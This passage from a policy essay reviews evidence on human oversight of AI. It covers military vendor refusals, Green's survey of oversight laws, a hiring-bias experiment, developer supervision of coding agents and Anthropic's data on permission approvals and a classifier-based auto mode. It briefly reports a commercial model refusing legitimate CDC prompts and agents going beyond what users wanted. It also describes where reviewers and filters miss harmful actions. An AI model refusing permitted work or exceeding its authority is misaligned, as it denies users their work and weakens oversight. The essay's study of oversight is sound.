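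A vendor could instead train a model to refuse certain tasks, which would work even where the vendor can't monitor its use. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. But a mistaken refusal in a weapon could get people killed. Training a model to refuse would also strengthen the government's case under the D.C. Circuit's reading, because a model that refuses a task denies the military a function more directly than a contract does. The government told Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might "surreptitiously" build its moral judgments into a model. A vendor could answer the charge of secrecy by disclosing and testing the model's limits, but it could not rely on good intentions as a defence under the September ruling.

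Competition weakens a vendor's position further. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. One company's condition does little if the customer can buy a similar model without it. Vendors could therefore impose human oversight on the state only by acting together, which might raise antitrust problems.

The courts cannot supply the missing rule either, because both cases concern how the government may treat a contractor, not whether a person must approve a strike. Even if Anthropic wins on every claim, the department can still decline to buy Claude and use another model, subject only to the directive.

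Congress could put the directive's requirements into a statute, which no secretary could rewrite or waive unless the statute allowed it. It could set a stricter rule for decisions to kill people than for shooting down missiles, and apply it to the CIA too. A statute that attached duties to the use of force, regardless of which model or contractor was involved, would avoid the argument over vendors' power. Congress would still have to define how much human judgment is enough, which the directive has left undefined since 2012.

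## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems and agents

Every human-oversight mandate assumes that people who check an AI system's work will notice when it is wrong. An act of Congress requiring an officer to approve every target would do little good if officers approved whatever the software proposed. The same concern applies to clinicians who sign denials and managers who read rankings. Researchers were testing whether reviewers catch such errors long before anyone built a general-purpose agent, and the results are mostly discouraging.

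### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen required that officials keep their discretion, and seven required that human involvement be "meaningful".

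Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs off on them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, because people find it hard to tell good predictions from bad ones. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction by frequently overriding a risk tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Helping reviewers understand the system did not reliably solve the problem. In some experiments explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

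Reviewers miss errors partly because the task is hard. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction. This applies less well to agents. Most engineers would notice that a command deletes the wrong database if they read it, but it is more often doubtful whether anyone reads an agent's commands.

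Green also argued that oversight policies do harm by making poor tools look safe. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed it without the score. As Green points out, there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have examined that accuracy directly.

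Nearly all of this evidence predates 2022 and concerns software that produces a score or a match. Later studies have tested reviewers who knew their software was biased and people who supervise agents.

### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account, and *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* is the same team's shorter conference paper.

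The team first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. It then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version ignored gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these candidates and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose performed well. The researchers gave 460 participants no AI advice, 474 advice from the fair version and 477 advice from the generic one. They also warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

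The warning had little apparent effect, since participants followed the generic advice as readily as the fair advice. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the software strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
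| Lending: points if the lender had followed the advice | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums completed by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums if the recruiter had followed the advice | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The advice therefore did not make the professionals more accurate, but they still absorbed some of its bias. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair version removed the preference for women, while the generic version pushed choices against Italians. The team's two publications differ on how the generic version affected women. The conference paper reports that it produced discrimination against them. The longer report's detailed analysis finds that it mainly offset the preference for women, and that a bias against women appeared among male participants.

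These results are a problem for any rule that treats disagreement with the software as a sign of independent judgment, as Colorado's new rules partly do. The professionals in this experiment went against the software's advice very often, but doing so didn't improve their choices.

The experiment has clear limits. It used an adding task rather than a real job, and participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average. They never learned how their choices had turned out, so they couldn't improve. The researchers also didn't test the software on people outside its training data, which may exaggerate the benefit of following its advice. Finally, participants used advice to make a decision rather than reviewing one that software had already made.

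Even so, the EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The lab is part of the European Commission, which proposed Article 14. Later interviews with 13 of the professionals may partly explain the finding. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

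### Where review has helped

Measured evidence of a benefit is much scarcer, and one of the clearer cases dates from 2020. Green acknowledges that evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. The county trains its staff and requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for an override. The staff presumably also had information about each call that the tool lacked. Older experiments found that it also helps to make people reach a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion, which a doctor cannot do when given a finished denial letter to review.

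Recent studies tend to describe the value of human judgment without measuring it. For example, in a case study of credit lending, the Berlin institute HIIG calls human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. The more useful recent evidence comes from software development. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites one study that found benefits when developers revised agents' fixes for critical bugs, and another that links good results to active, repeated involvement by the developer.

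Those developers worked under much better conditions than the recruiters. They could change the agent's work instead of only accepting or rejecting it and run the program to see whether it worked, and many presumably knew the code already. The second study's result may partly reflect skill, since good developers may both involve themselves more and get better results anyway. But the contrast with the recruiters suggests that review helps most when reviewers have their own knowledge of the case and soon find out if they were wrong, which a manager who rejects an applicant almost never does.

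### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted one of the first studies of what people do when they supervise agents. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used software agents several times a week, and 12 used them daily. The interviewers let the developers explain what oversight meant to them, then asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

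Much of the oversight took place before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent, divided large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it. Some found that correcting it midway didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and began again. This gives some support to the stop button in Article 14, although the developers stopped the agent to save a task, not to prevent harm.

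Developers spent most of their remaining effort reviewing the finished work. One claimed to read and approve "every single line". Others reviewed important products carefully and let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was tiring because there was a lot of unfamiliar code, and developers had to reread it after each correction in case other parts of the program had changed.

The developers relied on four shortcuts:

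- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and code for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to check, which seems fair, but each fails in a predictable way. An agent can depart from its plan. If it also wrote the tests, one misunderstanding can make both the code and the tests wrong. The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer read every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the code "looked legit", and released it.

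The developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, 12 of the 17 at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to have more trouble. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live supervision. Agents now work on much longer tasks.

Few developers seem to keep records that would let them check later what an agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study published in November 2026, found that only 20% of the developers it covered logged or audited their agents' actions. It recommends reviewing code and actions separately. This is sensible, because a reviewer could approve good code without learning that the agent had sent a password to the wrong server while writing it.

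### Approvals and interruptions

Usage data is a useful complement to interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to admit. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, largely about Claude Code, its programming agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command or file change, though they could turn this off.

Users turn off per-action approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

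Users were thus moving from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and intervene when needed. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and some surely are. In its analysis, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. A rising rate of interruption therefore doesn't prove that people catch dangerous actions more often.

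Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. These percentages are rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic couldn't see reviews elsewhere in a customer's business.

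Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue. On its own, a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because if 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all requests.

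Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about taste or method, but they show that people will push back when asked about the whole task at a moment when they are thinking about it. This fits the proposal by Baum and colleagues that overseers do most of their work before the agent acts.

Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that automatically approve certain commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

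### One dangerous command

Anthropic paid for a controlled test of whether people read what they approve. A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

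Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* had hypothesized that people review less closely as they receive more requests, and this drop is some of the best evidence for it so far.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI model blocks any agent action it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding a person as a second check would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

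Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace, and the test's design may have favored the product. The testers had no stake in the code, and someone who sees a command to delete her own company's database would probably be more careful. An agent with a good filter would also interrupt people less, so they might pay more attention to the remaining requests. Data from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and the two groups may do different kinds of work.

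Even if the true figure were three times 13.6%, most dangerous commands would still get through. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Auto mode falls back on manual approval only after repeated blocks. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Under a decision duty that requires a person's approval, a company may add an automated check, but the check doesn't count toward compliance, even if it catches six times as many dangerous actions as the person does.

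### Four hundred actions a day

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions a day and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each, or about 67 minutes in total. If 1% of the actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 30% of those, about one of the four harmful actions is stopped and three get through. At the rate in Anthropic's test, three or four get through.

Now suppose that software ranks the actions by risk and sends only the riskiest 5%, or 20 a day, to the reviewer. The number of harmful actions that get through is

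4 × (1 − s × c)

where s is the share of harmful actions that the software places among the 20, and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. At ten seconds each, the review takes just over three minutes. A company that kept the original 67 minutes could instead spend more than three minutes on each action.

| What the person reviews | s | c | Daily review time | Harmful actions that get through |
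|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 actions | – | 30% | 67 minutes | 2.8 |
| All 400 actions | – | 13.6% | 67 minutes | 3.5 |
| Riskiest 20, quickly | 83% | 30% | 3 minutes | 3.0 |
| Riskiest 20, slowly | 83% | 70% | 67 minutes | 1.7 |
| Riskiest 20, slowly, with a poor ranking | 50% | 70% | 67 minutes | 2.6 |

Selecting which actions to review saves a great deal of time but does not by itself prevent more harm. It does so only if the reviewer uses the saved time to look properly, and the 70% in the table is an untested assumption. There is some reason for hope, because about one in six of the selected actions would be harmful, compared with one in a hundred before, and a reviewer who regularly finds something wrong has more reason to keep reading.

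An earlier test supports the 83% figure. Anthropic's filter missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. But employees or later checks had already noticed those 52 cases, and software may also find it harder to detect harm that nobody noticed. If the 83% held, automatically blocking whatever the filter flagged would let through fewer than one harmful action a day and wrongly stop one or two harmless ones, which is better than any row in the table. A person might then be most useful for releasing actions the filter had stopped by mistake.

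All of this depends on harm being visible in the action itself, as it is when an agent deletes files, pays a deposit or emails a customer list. But *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes harm that builds up from steps that each look acceptable. In the case of the furniture company's hiring agent, all 280 rejections are the same kind of action and carry much the same apparent risk, and the unfair ones differ only in the reasoning behind them. Ranking the rejections by risk would give a reviewer little help in finding the unfair ones, so somebody would have to read the CVs.

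### Testing the reviewers first

Because human review is weak, Green proposes making institutions prove that it works before they rely on it. His two-stage proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, concerns governments.

The agency would first have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm. Some uses, such as Green's example of police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it planned to have people work with the algorithm, it would have to show that they could do so. Researchers would run experiments with ordinary people, then with the officials who would use the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring those officials once the tool was in service. Without good evidence, the agency would have to assume that the oversight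 didn't work.

The agency would then publish its case and couldn't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that lets the city council decide whether departments may use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use the existing procedure for public comment on new regulations.

None of the 41 policies required such tests of people and algorithms together. Anthropic's experiment, whatever its faults, suggests that they are practical. A company could run a cheaper version itself. The furniture company could slip a few strong applications into the rejection pile and see whether its manager picked any out. An insurer could do the same with treatment requests that its own rules plainly cover. A failed test would be much better evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors than a log showing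 that the reviewer had opened each file.

The proposal is harder to apply to private users of general-purpose agents. A small firm has no council to approve its plans and can't test its staff on every task that someone might give an agent. Vendors could do more of the testing, but they have an interest in the result, as Anthropic did. Tests also go out of date when the vendor replaces the model. A requirement to test reviewers would probably work best for a few serious decisions, such as hiring or medical denials, where the same staff see the same kind of case every day.

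### Responsibility and appeals

Someone could accept all this evidence and still defend human-oversight mandates. Even a reviewer who misses most errors gives an institution someone who must answer for the decision, and gives the person affected, such as a rejected applicant, someone to appeal to.

Green thinks responsibility usually falls, wrongly, on the people with the least power. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The system's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have done better, but the chief and the vendors had chosen the tool. If a mandate makes a junior employee approve 400 actions a day, that employee could be blamed in the same way when one of the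 actions does damage.

This is a strong objection to naming the nearest employee, but a law can still require a person whom the applicant can reach while holding the company responsible for the result. California's law on health insurers already does something like this.

The case for human review is stronger for appeals than for routine approvals. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, that the remedy often comes too late, and that reviewers who overrule software tend to do so badly. The first two objections are serious. The third seems weaker here, because appeals share several of the conditions under which review has helped. The reviewer sees far fewer cases, has more time for each, and hears from someone who knows the facts and has a reason to point out the mistake. Appeals still offer applicants very little if a company's reviewers uphold every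 rejection, and none of the studies here measured how often appeals correct errors.
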